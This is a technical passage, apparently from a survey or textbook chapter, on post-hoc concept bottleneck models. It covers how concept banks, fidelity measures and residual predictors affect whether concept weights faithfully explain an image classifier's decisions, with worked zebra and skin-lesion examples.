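A flat boundary must also be able to separate embeddings of images that have a concept from those of images that don't. Suppose that striped images have either −2 or 2 in one entry of the embedding, plain images have 0, and the other entries don't help to tell them apart. The embedding contains information about stripes, but no single cut-off separates the two groups, so a linear SVM can't find a useful concept vector. Koh and colleagues found signs of this limitation when they fitted linear probes to an ordinary network for knee x-rays. The correlation between predicted and true concept values averaged 0.72, compared with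 0.84 for networks they had trained to predict the concepts. They call high concept accuracy "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for interpreting a network after training. A low correlation can also mean that the network never learned the concept, and a linear probe alone can't distinguish this from a concept that the network represents nonlinearly.

The concept bank has to be rich enough for the task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who introduced the method, left open whether concepts chosen by people could handle a task as large as ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. *Concepts from Representations* handles ImageNet with concepts chosen mostly by machine. Its method extracts recurring patterns from CLIP's embeddings, has a multimodal language model describe the images that show each pattern most strongly, and keeps the descriptions whose text vectors best reconstruct the embeddings.

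With a newer transformer version of CLIP, this model averages 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe. On ImageNet it slightly outperforms the probe, 84.48% to 83.90%. It trails the probe most on HAM10000, by 1.8 percentage points, where general-purpose language models may lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumours.

The same work also compares methods on CLIP's older ResNet-50. Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, accuracy is 77.0% for the linear probe, 68.0% for the original PCBM and 76.9% for the new model. A frozen backbone therefore doesn't force a large loss in accuracy, and a different concept bank and way of computing scores can recover most of what the original PCBM loses. This makes sense because a bank selected to reconstruct the embedding gives the classifier nearly all the information a linear probe gets. Accuracy levels off at around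 300 concepts and falls when the concepts come from a different image encoder, so a bank that suits one network may not suit another.

The last requirement, a matching text encoder, applies only when concept names replace labelled images. The bird and skin PCBMs did not use a text encoder, and they still performed nearly as well as the original networks on the data those networks were trained for. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists the PCBM's backbone as "Any VLM", meaning any vision-language model such as CLIP, but this describes only the version with text concepts.

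### Language models

One could also build a PCBM for a text classifier that sorts reviews or emails into a few categories, since it too has embeddings and a fixed list of classes. Building one for a model that writes text is harder, because at every step the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which are words and word fragments. With 50,000 tokens and 500 concepts, the new classifier would have 25 million weights, and a reader would need an explanation for each token of the answer.

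Recent work on concepts and language models mostly avoids this problem. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) inserts small modules at selected layers of a text model. Each module computes concept values from every token's embedding, and a gate can switch a concept off for one token but not others. In the classification experiments, the modules include a nonlinear step, so unlike concept activation vectors, they don't depend on a flat boundary. A variant works with text-generating models but isn't meant for open-ended generation.

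*Chat-CBM* (2025) puts a frozen language model after the bottleneck, in place of the PCBM's linear classifier. Another model predicts which concepts an input shows, and the language model picks the class from the names of those concepts and some background knowledge about the task. This doesn't convert the language model into a concept bottleneck, because its internal representation stays as opaque as before.

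### Keeping the original head

A different way to convert a trained network is to put the bottleneck in the middle and keep the layers after it. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *AnyCBMs*, train two small networks for this. One predicts concepts from the embedding h at some layer, and the other turns the concepts back into an embedding for a later layer, where the original network takes over again. Write φ for the part of the network between the two layers, ψ_c for the concept predictor and ψ_y for the way back. The aim is

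ψ_y(ψ_c(h)) = φ(h),

so that the detour through the concepts gives the later layers the same input as before.

In practice, the method matches the original network only approximately. Dominici and colleagues show that if the mapping from concepts back to embeddings is trained separately on yes-or-no concepts, k concepts can produce at most 2ᵏ different embeddings. Ten concepts could produce only 1,024, while the original network can produce a different embedding for almost every image. The method also needs concept labels, and they tested it only on CUB and on deciding whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. On both tasks, its AUROC was within 0.002 of the original network's.

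One of their experiments illustrates how AnyCBM differs from a PCBM. They trained the original network on coloured digits, and both the AnyCBM modules and an ordinary concept bottleneck model on grey ones. On coloured digits, AnyCBM and the original network were both 98.6% accurate, while the ordinary bottleneck model was only 74.4% accurate. On grey digits, the original network dropped to 89.7% and AnyCBM to 89.8%, while the ordinary bottleneck model reached 99.3%. AnyCBM's accuracy stayed close to the original network's on both sets because it still relied on that network's later layers. A PCBM trained on the true labels of the grey digits might well have beaten the original network there, since its classifier doesn't depend on the original head.

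## Whose decision boundary the explanation describes

Suppose a hospital already runs the skin-lesion network and builds a PCBM from it. The original classifier head and the new one, which uses eight concept scores, share a backbone, but each has its own decision boundary. Whether the concept weights explain the diagnosis depends on which head makes it.

### Three ways to use the concepts

The hospital could retire the original head and let the PCBM make the diagnosis. Write sᵢ for the score of concept i, uᵢ for its weight for "malignant" minus its weight for "benign", and b for the difference between the two constants. The diagnosis then changes exactly where

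u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + u₈s₈ + b = 0,

so the weights and constants of the PCBM define the boundary. The same holds for the bird model of Koh and colleagues. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, point out that nobody needs to check an explanation against a model when the two are the same thing. The eight scores may still measure something other than the concepts they are named after, but the weights really are those of the classifier in use.

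The hospital could instead keep the original head, perhaps because its doctors have spent years checking that head's diagnoses, and present the PCBM's weights as the reasons for them. The PCBM then serves as a surrogate, a simpler model used to explain the network. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of concept methods, describes surrogates that take concept outputs from a finished network and approximate what the network does. Such a surrogate is informative only to the extent that it approximates the network well. But a PCBM is trained without the original head, so replacing that head with one that always gave the opposite diagnosis would leave the trained PCBM unchanged.

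In the loosest option, the concept head only reports concept scores. The screen shows "malignant" from the original head beside a high score for blue whitish veils, and no classifier connects the two. The veil scores could be accurate every time even if the original head did not use veils, just as the sparrow head did not use the "water" direction that a probe could detect perfectly. A doctor would still naturally take the veils as the reason for the diagnosis.

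Papers differ on whether a PCBM is meant to replace the original model or explain it. Kumar and Ahuja count it among the models meant to replace the original. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, take the same view of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model, which they describe as solving the same task without trying to approximate the ordinary network. But Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SurroCBM*, cite the PCBM paper as work on explaining already trained models. Yuksekgonul and colleagues open the PCBM paper by asking whether a skin-lesion classifier encodes irregular streaks in its embedding and later uses them for its prediction. The concept bank can help determine whether the embedding encodes the streaks, but the PCBM can't show whether the classifier uses them, because it discards the part of the network that would do so.

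On CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the "original model" was a newly trained linear probe, so there was no earlier decision to explain. The PCBM and the probe are two new solutions to the same task. Only the bird and HAM10000 networks came with their own heads.

### Two boundaries that agree on all the training data

The zebra example shows how two classifiers can agree on every image anyone has checked and still have different boundaries. The PCBM in that example computes z₁ + 2z₂. Suppose that the original head computes z₁ + 2z₃, that a positive score from either classifier means "zebra", and that z₂ equals z₃ in every training image. For instance, z₂ could respond to manes and z₃ to dry grass in the background, which always appear together in those images.

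Both classifiers give the earlier image, (1, 2, 2), a score of 5. Their scores also match on all the other training images, and they would match on a test set from the same source.

A horse in a stable has the embedding (−1, 1, 0), meaning no stripes, some mane and no grass. Its stripes score is −1 and its mane score is 1/2. The PCBM gives mane a weight of 4, so the total is −1 + 4 × 1/2 = +1, and it wrongly classifies the horse as a zebra. The original head computes −1 + 2 × 0 = −1, which is correctly classified as not a zebra. That head gives z₂ a weight of zero, so mane plays no part in its decision.

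The explanation was already wrong about the original head on (1, 2, 2), though nobody would have noticed there. It attributes 4 of the 5 points to the mane, but the original head got those 4 points from the grass, which isn't in the concept bank. The vectors perpendicular to the two boundaries, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), are about 78 degrees apart, so the boundaries are much closer to being perpendicular than to coinciding.

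More photographs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the head z₁ + t·z₂ + (2 − t)·z₃ gives the same outputs on them for every value of t. Entries of a real embedding will rarely be exactly equal, but many are likely to be correlated, and the stronger the correlation between two entries, the less the training data determine how a classifier splits its weight between them.

### What two accuracies reveal about disagreement

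Published accuracies limit how often a PCBM and an original model can choose different classes. Call the accuracies a and b, with a the higher. Both models can be right on at most a share b of the images. On at least a − b, then, the better model is right and the other is wrong, and there they disagree. For the upper limit, two right answers are always the same answer, so every disagreement involves at least one mistake. The two models' mistakes together cover at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the images, which happens when no image fools both. The share of images on which they disagree therefore lies between

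|a − b| and (1 − a) + (1 − b), with the second figure capped at 1.

The table applies this to the accuracies that Yuksekgonul and colleagues report.

| Dataset and concepts | Original | PCBM | Least possible disagreement | Most possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, labelled | 0.612 | 0.588 | 2.4% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10, labelled | 0.888 | 0.777 | 11.1% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, text | 0.888 | 0.833 | 5.5% | 27.9% |
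| CIFAR-100, labelled | 0.701 | 0.520 | 18.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100, text | 0.701 | 0.600 | 10.1% | 69.9% |

These figures are limits on the disagreement rather than measurements of it. The bird models have the closest accuracies, but their range is the widest because both make many mistakes and could make different ones. If their mistakes were statistically independent, both would be right on 36% of the photographs and both wrong on 16%, so they would disagree on between 48% and 64%, depending on how often their wrong answers matched. The true figure is probably well below that, since both classifiers use the same embeddings and should find many of the same photographs hard.

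The limits don't apply to individual images on the datasets scored by AUROC or mean average precision. AUROC is measured over pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion, so on HAM10000 the same argument shows that the two models rank between 1.6% and 9.0% of such pairs differently. The number of patients who would get a different diagnosis also depends on the score above which each model classifies a lesion as malignant.

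To measure the disagreement, one would only have to run both classifiers on the same test images and count how often their predictions differ. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report such a count for the CIFAR datasets, but it compares the PCBM with PCBM-h, the hybrid with a second predictor, not with the original model.

### Grades of fidelity

Counting matching classes is a crude test of fidelity, which is how closely the model behind an explanation reproduces the outputs of the network it is said to explain. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) calls this property faithfulness and defines three grades of it. In what follows, F(x) is the full list of class scores the network gives image x, and E(x) is the list the explanation gives.

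- Most faithful: E(x) equals F(x) for every possible image.
- Somewhat faithful: the explanation minimises the distance ‖F(x) − E(x)‖, summed over a chosen set of images with concept labels.
- Least faithful: the explanation minimises the cross-entropy between its output and the class the network predicts, over the same set of images.

Two heads can always pick the same class and still give different scores. For example, a copy of the original head with every weight multiplied by five has the same boundary and always picks the same class. But where the original gives a score of 0.5, and so a probability of 0.62, the copy gives 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. That difference in probability would matter to a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy.

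The zebra PCBM matches the original head's scores and classes on all the training images, but it fails the strictest grade, which requires agreement on every possible image. Ramaswamy and colleagues set that grade aside as intractable because nobody can minimise a loss over all possible images. Two linear classifiers on one embedding can be compared directly, however, because they give the same scores everywhere if their weights in embedding space and their constants match. Here the weights differ: the PCBM has (1, 2, 0) and the original head has (1, 0, 2). Further training couldn't fix this, because every combination of the "stripes" and "mane" vectors has a zero in third place.

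Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the two weaker grades on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise types of scene, such as bedrooms and crosswalks. Their explanations used 16 or 32 concepts, with labels from a separate image collection. With continuous concept scores like a PCBM's, the explanation fitted to the network's full outputs had an average distance from those outputs of 0.93 for telling indoor from outdoor scenes and 2.20 for distinguishing 20 specific scenes. For the explanation fitted only to the predicted class, the distances were 15.08 and 23.80.

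Part of that gap may be only a difference in scale. Two lists of probabilities can't be further apart than √2, about 1.41, so these distances must refer to raw scores. Training on the predicted class does little to limit the size of those scores, as with the copy whose weights are five times too large.

Changing the objective also changed which concepts carried the most weight. For "bedroom", again with graded scores, the three concepts with the largest weights, positive or negative, were "wardrobe", "pitcher" and "flag" when the explanation matched full outputs, and "clock", "lamp" and "wardrobe" when it matched the predicted class. Ramaswamy and colleagues made six explanations of each scene, varying both the grade of faithfulness and the way they encoded the concepts. Any two of them typically shared only one or two of their top ten concepts. Some of this disagreement arose because each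 encoding had its own list of candidate concepts. Still, if two ways of imitating the same network can produce such different lists, there is little reason to trust a list from a PCBM that was never trained to imitate it.

### Training a bottleneck to match the network

Turning a PCBM into a deliberate surrogate requires changing only the target. The concept bank and the penalty can stay as they are. For the least faithful grade, the y in the loss L(g(s(x)), y) becomes the class the original network predicts instead of the true class. To match its probabilities as well, write pₖ for the probability the network gives class k and qₖ for the PCBM's, and use the loss

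−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … ).

Suppose the network that mistook a wolf for a husky gives "husky" a probability of 0.7 and "wolf" 0.3. Training the PCBM on the predicted class pushes its probability for "husky" towards 1. Training it on the full probabilities pushes that value towards 0.7, because the loss is smallest when the PCBM's probabilities match the network's. The PCBM then reproduces the network's uncertainty as well as its error. Neither method requires true labels, since the network can produce the training target for any image.

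In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) argue that retraining on true labels changes how a classifier gets from features to class probabilities, so they use this loss instead. They train a small network to map a frozen classifier's embeddings into a text encoder's space, where the name of each class provides its weights. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points over some 40 ImageNet classifiers. A small drop in accuracy doesn't establish agreement with the original classifier. ResNet-50 went from 76.13% to 75.80%, which is compatible with disagreement on anything from 0.3% to 48% of images, but the high end is very unlikely because the loss rewards agreement on each image.

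Their concept bottleneck adds another step without that safeguard. It scores the transferred embedding against 20,000 common English words, filtered to remove class names and near-synonyms, and weights each word by its similarity to the class name. If f is the transferred embedding, C the matrix of concept vectors and U the matrix of class vectors, the class scores change from fUᵀ to fCᵀCUᵀ. Sammani and colleagues note that the two are equal when CᵀC is the identity matrix, but the method does not enforce this. The 0.2-point drop is for the classifier without the concepts.

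Matching outputs wouldn't fix the zebra example either. The PCBM already reproduces the original head's outputs on every training image, so the new loss would have nothing to correct. Exposing the difference requires images that contain a mane or grass but not both.

Kazhdan and colleagues train their concept model on the network's own output labels. They used dSprites for one of their two test cases. It is a collection of generated pictures in which shape, size, position and other properties occur in every combination. A network that always names the shape correctly on these pictures must be using shape, because no other property predicts it. For their other test case, the CUB bird dataset, they acknowledge that they don't know which concepts the network learned.

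Pan and colleagues generate the missing images. Their surrogate learns its own concepts, together with a decoder that turns concept values back into a picture. Its objective is the sum of three terms, for reconstructing the picture, matching the original network's output, and keeping the explanation simple. After the first round of training, they hold fixed the concepts that seem to matter for a class, vary the others at random, decode the results into new pictures, and train the surrogate to match the network on those as well. A generated horse in a stable would show that the zebra PCBM disagrees with the network, but it is unclear whether a decoder that had seen manes only in dry grass could draw one.

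A method can also reintroduce the true labels at a later stage. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from thousands of unnamed patterns in a frozen backbone's embeddings. In each round it adds the pattern that best accounts for what the current selection misses in the outputs of a "teacher", which for images is a small neural network on the same backbone. But it trains the final classifier on the true classes, so they determine how much each concept counts, while the teacher only guides which concepts appear.

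Averaged over six image datasets, this takes 145 concepts and lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points relative to the teacher. In one experiment on sentences from medical abstracts, where the teacher was much weaker, the bottleneck was about 16 points more accurate than the teacher. By the lower limit derived above, the two must disagree on at least 16% of sentences when every class is weighted equally. A larger accuracy gain would raise this minimum, leaving the bottleneck less able to explain the teacher's decisions.

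Stammer and colleagues warn that choosing concepts to match a teacher will reproduce any shortcut the teacher takes. This is desirable in an explanation, because someone checking whether a skin classifier relies on rulers in the photographs needs a surrogate that relies on them if the classifier does. They also note that the method can't find a concept missing from its pool, even if the teacher depends on it. The zebra bank has the same problem because it lacks a concept for dry grass.

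*Explain via Any Concept* (2024) avoids fitting a new classifier. The method trains a network whose embeddings line up with CLIP's, then rebuilds the weights of the trained head out of text concept vectors. Doing the same with the zebra head gives

(1, 0, 2) = 1 × stripes + 0 × mane + (0, 0, 2).

This answer is correct for the original head. It gives "mane" a weight of zero and leaves a remainder, twice as long as the "stripes" part, that no concept explains. The alignment with CLIP matters only for text concepts. With vectors learned from labelled images, the same calculation would work for any linear head whose weights are available, including the original heads of the bird and skin networks.

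### Measuring fidelity

Many tests of concept explanations work by deletion: remove the concepts that the explanation ranks highest and see how much the network's output changes. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, give an exact recipe for a concept with vector v. They replace the embedding h with

h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v,

the nearest embedding on which the concept scores zero, and pass it through the rest of the network. Deleting "mane" from (1, 2, 2) this way gives (1, 0, 2). The PCBM's score drops from 5 to 1 and the original head's stays at 5, so the test catches the mismatch.

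Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests for two reasons. It is unclear what deleting a concept means, because setting its value to zero may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. The altered embedding may also be unlike anything a real image produces, as (1, 0, 2) is in the zebra data, and a nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on such embeddings. Li and colleagues checked whether their measures give repeatable results and relate to one another as they should, but a measure could pass those checks and still rely on unrealistic embeddings. The objection about unrealistic embeddings is much stronger when several nonlinear layers follow the deletion than when a linear head does, because a linear head applies the same formula to every embedding.

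Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, leaves the embedding alone. They designed it for unsupervised explanations, which discover concept vectors in a finished network without labels and give each vector an importance for each class. The SURF surrogate multiplies the score of each concept by its importance and adds up the products:

score of class c = α₁P₁(h) + α₂P₂(h) + …,

where Pₖ(h) is the score of concept k and αₖ its importance for class c. Nothing in this formula needs training. Kumar and Ahuja want it to be simple because it represents the reasoning a person has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.

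SURF then compares the surrogate with the network in two ways. The first is the average absolute difference between their class scores. The second, which SURF calls an Earth Mover's Distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, and ranges from 0 to 1. On the image of the horse in the stable, the zebra PCBM gives "zebra" a probability of 0.73 and the original head gives it 0.27, so the second distance is 0.46, compared with zero on every training image.

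To test the measure, Kumar and Ahuja took a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object and expressed its own head as an explanation, with one vector and one importance per class. They then randomised the importances, and then the vectors too. A sound measure should give a worse score each time. SURF's probability distance rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883. Only the rise is informative, because the formula copies a linear head, which guarantees the initial zero.

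Two earlier measures failed this check. The measure from a method called ICE still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it never uses them. The measure from ConceptSHAP trains a surrogate network with about a million parameters to turn concept scores back into an embedding. One version of this surrogate picked the same class as the original model on 9% of images with the perfect explanation and on 98% with the completely random one. A network with that many parameters can extract the class from random directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues similarly found that random vectors raise the accuracy of post-hoc CBMs.

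The check also showed a weakness in counting how often the surrogate and the network predict the same class. With the right vectors but random importances, the surrogate still matched the network on 97.5% of images, although its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

Kumar and Ahuja then ran SURF on seven existing methods, with five concepts per class, on the same ResNet-50.

| Method | Average error in class scores | Probability distance | Same top class |
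|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

They conclude that none of the seven is faithful to the network. SURF has no fixed passing mark, so this is a judgement, but a fair one for most of the table. Even the sparse autoencoder, which describes each image with a few directions from a large learned set, puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Its result also depends on the network. On VGG11, an older image network, its probability distance was 0.567 and it picked the same class as the network only 62% of the time. In a separate test on estimating ages from photographs, its output differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, while the network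 was off by 5.14 years.

Kumar and Ahuja exclude PCBMs from these numbers because they treat them as replacements for the original model. One cause they give for the poor scores also wouldn't apply to PCBMs. Most of the seven methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, and those concepts describe other images badly. A PCBM uses one concept bank for all classes and fits its weights on images from all of them. But it fits those weights to the true labels, so running SURF on a PCBM and an original head would measure how closely two separate solutions to the same task happen to agree.

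## The residual path that bypasses the concepts

The zebra PCBM cannot reproduce the original head because nothing in its concept bank responds to dry grass. Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected real concept banks to have similar gaps, such as a missing descriptor of skin lesions. People have little reason to adopt a more readable model if it is less accurate than the one they already have. PCBM-h compensates for such gaps through its residual path, a second predictor that reads the whole embedding.

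### Training the second predictor

The builder starts with a finished PCBM and freezes its concept vectors and its classifier g. The second predictor, r, has its own weights and constant for each class:

r(h) = w_r · h + b_r.

The model adds the two outputs, so the total score is

g(s(x)) + r(h),

where s(x) is the list of concept scores for image x and h is its embedding. Training adjusts only w_r and b_r to make this total predict the true class. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the idea from statistics, where one can fit a simple model first and then fit a more flexible one to the error that remains, the residual. They also put a small penalty on the squares of r's weights.

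The concept weights are fixed before r is trained, so they can't reflect anything r learns. A PCBM-h therefore has the same concept weights as the PCBM inside it, whether r contributes nothing or decides every prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point this out and add that the net effect of the concepts may change once the residual is added.

In embedding space, the concept part of PCBM-h is equivalent to a linear head with some weights w_c. Adding the residual weights w_r makes the whole model a linear head with weights w_c + w_r. Since w_r can be any vector, setting it to w − w_c produces any head w. PCBM-h can therefore represent every decision boundary that a linear probe can, and the concept bank no longer restricts it.

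Without the penalty on r, training could reach the same best total with a good concept bank or with random vectors, and only the displayed explanation would differ. The penalty pulls the total towards the concept part, but it limits the size of r's weights, not r's share of the decision. The accuracy of a PCBM-h is therefore very weak evidence about its concepts.

### A residual that cancels a concept

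In the zebra example, manes and dry grass always appeared together in the training photographs, so r would have had nothing to correct. Suppose the builder now adds photographs of horses in stables, with embeddings like (−1, 1, 0). The PCBM gives this horse a zebra score of +1, which is wrong. Training could fix the mistake with the residual −2z₂ + 2z₃, which contributes −2 and brings the total to −1. On the earlier zebra, (1, 2, 2), the same residual contributes −4 + 4 = 0, and the score stays at 5. For any embedding, the total is

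(z₁ + 2z₂) + (−2z₂ + 2z₃) = z₁ + 2z₃.

This is the original head, so the model has recovered its accuracy. But z₂, the entry that responds to manes, has cancelled out. Moving an embedding by one "mane" vector, (0, 2, 0), raises the concept part by 4 and lowers the residual by 4. The explanation still shows a weight of 4 for mane and 1 for stripes, so mane has the largest weight but no effect on the decision.

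The weight of 4 remains correct if someone overwrites the mane score by hand and leaves the embedding unchanged. No photograph can produce that change, because both parts of the model take the same embedding as input.

A real residual will rarely cancel a concept this neatly, and the penalty on its weights makes complete cancellation less likely, but the training objective does not rule it out.

### The consistency analysis

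Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked whether the residual overrides the concepts. They compared each PCBM's predictions with those of its PCBM-h on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the 170 labelled concepts. They grouped the images by the PCBM's confidence, the probability it gives its chosen class. When confidence was high, the PCBM was usually right and the two models usually agreed. Most disagreements came at low confidence, where the PCBM was often wrong. They conclude that the residual changes predictions only to fix mistakes.

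The residual improves accuracy, but it also changes many predictions. The share of predictions on which two models disagree is at least the difference in their accuracies, so the residual changed at least 9.4% of predictions on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100, where it raised accuracy from 52% to 68%.

In all these cases the concept part scored another class highest. If the PCBM predicts "maple" and the residual corrects this to "oak", a user who asks why the model predicted "oak" gets a list of concepts whose contributions still add up to "maple". At least 16 of every 68 correct answers on CIFAR-100, nearly a quarter, are of this kind.

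The link with confidence is also partly arithmetic. With two classes, adding 1 to the score of one raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if they are tied, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 if it already leads by 4. A residual that had the same influence on every score would therefore change confident predictions least and would seldom reverse them.

The mane no longer affects this PCBM-h's decisions, but the model would still pass the consistency analysis perfectly. On the original zebra photographs, z₂ equals z₃, the residual is zero, and the PCBM and PCBM-h always agree, with identical confidence. On the horses in stables, the residual changes the prediction only when doing so corrects a mistake.

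Yuksekgonul and colleagues concede that the residual "may dominate when the bottleneck is insufficient". They suggest limiting it explicitly in future work, and point to the regularizer of PIE, a method for tabular data that combines an interpretable part with a more complicated one. The risk of dominance matters because an insufficient bottleneck is the reason for using PCBM-h.

### Measuring and limiting its share

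Switching off a model's residual path shows how much the model relies on it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replace the path's output with a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images on which the model still predicts the same class. They describe how PCBM-h fits this framework but don't test it. If r is dropped rather than replaced, the changed predictions counted above imply that at most 90.6% of predictions on CIFAR-10 and 84% on CIFAR-100 stay the same.

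Measuring the score precisely requires a fairly large test set. Debot and Marra write that a score of 60% measured on 1,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%.

They also turn the measure into a training penalty on the difference between predictions with and without the residual path. In their experiments, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the path, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits, which contain everything the model needs.

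In one model close to PCBM-h, with a single linear layer on top of its concepts and residual path, the penalty lowered accuracy on photographs of celebrities only from 84.94% to 84.75%. It also shifted the largest weights for "young" from unnamed entries of the residual path to concepts such as grey hair. A different model added the output of its residual path to that of a concept part trained to solve the task by itself, much as PCBM-h does. That arrangement alone raised the independence score only slightly.

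On the digit task, linear models could be accurate or independent of the residual path, but not both. Debot and Marra explain this with the example of a class that applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate this class, so a linear model needs the residual path to predict it, even though its concept list is complete. A PCBM-h may also use its residual for combinations of concepts already in its bank, and adding more concepts would not necessarily prevent this.

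The independence score has the same limitation as the consistency analysis because it compares only predicted classes. If horses in stables made up 1% of the test photographs, the zebra PCBM-h would score about 99%.

### Keeping the residual apart from the concepts

Another approach is to stop the residual from carrying information that the concepts already contain. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) note that PCBM-h does nothing to prevent this overlap. They tested three remedies on models that train a concept layer and a residual layer together. The first penalizes correlation between the two layers, and the second, whitening, rescales their outputs to remove correlation. The third penalizes mutual information between the layers, which is zero only when their outputs are statistically independent.

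To see which layer a model relied on, they replaced either its concept values with those of another image chosen at random or its residual with random values. The table gives the resulting accuracies. For CIFAR-100, the concepts were the dataset's 20 broad categories, and knowing an image's category narrows the answer to five classes.

| Residual | CIFAR-100, unchanged | Random concepts | Random residual | CUB, unchanged | Random concepts | Random residual |
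|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Correlation penalty | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Whitening | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Without a remedy, the models hardly used their concepts. Swapping the concepts of a CIFAR-100 image for those of a different image lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Removing correlation made no difference on CIFAR-100, probably because correlation captures only linear relationships and the residual can encode a category in other ways. The mutual information penalty did make the model depend on its concepts, without lowering accuracy on CIFAR-100, though accuracy on CUB fell by three points.

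PCBM-h differs from these models because its concept part is trained on the task by itself before the residual is added. This should make the full model less likely to ignore its concepts, so the figures show a general risk of residual paths but don't estimate how large that risk is for PCBM-h.

A simple geometric version of the idea for PCBM-h would require r's weights to be perpendicular to every concept vector. Moving an embedding along a concept vector would then leave the residual unchanged, so the residual could no longer cancel the concept's effect. In the zebra example, this allows only residuals of the form t·z₃. With the constants left at zero, none of these can change the score of the horse in the stable, which stays at +1 because its z₃ is zero.

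The frozen weight on mane causes the problem. If the concept weights and the perpendicular residual could train together, the model could reach z₁ + 2z₃ with a weight of 1 on stripes, a weight of 0 on mane, and 2z₃ from the residual. The accuracy would be the same, but the explanation would no longer attribute any of the score to mane, and it would show how much of the score came from outside the named concepts.

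Debot and Marra argue that separating the residual from the concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary for an interpretable decision. A residual that shares nothing with the concepts can still determine the class through other information, such as the dry grass here. And a model that doesn't use its residual is interpretable whatever the residual contains.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a reason not to make the residual completely independent of the concepts. When a user corrects a concept, an ordinary residual does not change, so it may still carry the old, wrong information. Their model learns how concepts and residual values vary together and uses this to update the residual after each correction. For instance, if the covariance of a residual value with a concept is half the concept's variance, raising the concept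 by 2 raises the expected residual value by 1. They want the residual to depend on the concepts enough for corrections to change it, but not to duplicate them, because it would then add nothing.

They report that their method is more accurate than competing models on incomplete concept sets, including CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts, and that corrections remain effective. But unlike a PCBM, it needs concept labels for the training images.

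### Drawing a fuller bank from the network

A concept bank that covered more of the embedding would leave less for the residual to capture. Marcou and colleagues describe an intermediate step, the incremental residual model of Shang and colleagues, which learns residual directions and then tries to match them with named concepts. Other methods start from the network's own representation and try to avoid using a residual.

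PCBM-ReD, the ImageNet-scale model that *Concepts from Representations* introduced in January 2026, finds its patterns with a sparse autoencoder that learns four times as many patterns as the embedding has entries. For each pattern, a language model proposes ten possible concepts from descriptions of the 20 images that show the pattern most strongly. It also rates the concepts from 1 to 10 for how visible and useful they are, and PCBM-ReD keeps those rated above 6. PCBM-ReD then adds concepts one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the reconstruction of the embeddings and skipping any that is a combination of concepts already chosen.

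The result expresses each embedding as

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + ε,

where aⱼ is the amount of concept j and ε is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce. PCBM-h would let its second predictor read ε. PCBM-ReD throws ε away and still comes within about 0.4 percentage points of a linear probe on average.

Another experiment is more informative about fidelity because it leaves the head unchanged. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each embedding with the text vectors of the class names. Replacing the original embeddings with rebuilt ones changed average accuracy from 69.69% to 69.73%, and no dataset's accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the predictions match, but large disagreement is unlikely with the same head and nearly the same embeddings.

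The method's drawback is the length of its explanations. It is supposed to use only a few concepts per image, but its search for the right number starts at 650. The CLIP model in the main experiments has embeddings with 768 entries, so 650 independent concept vectors span most of the space. With that many concepts, the bottleneck comes close to rewriting the embedding in new coordinates.

Users see only the top three concepts. For one correctly classified Tibetan terrier, these include "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" and "an animal with a black-tipped tail", which is also the top concept for a cockerel. In a study with 39 volunteers, PCBM-ReD's explanations got better ratings overall than those built from concepts a language model had written without seeing the images, although they did worse on food. The volunteers rated plausibility, judging whether the concepts were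 visible, fitted the image and seemed to explain the class. Even when the top three concepts are plausible, they can leave out most of the score.

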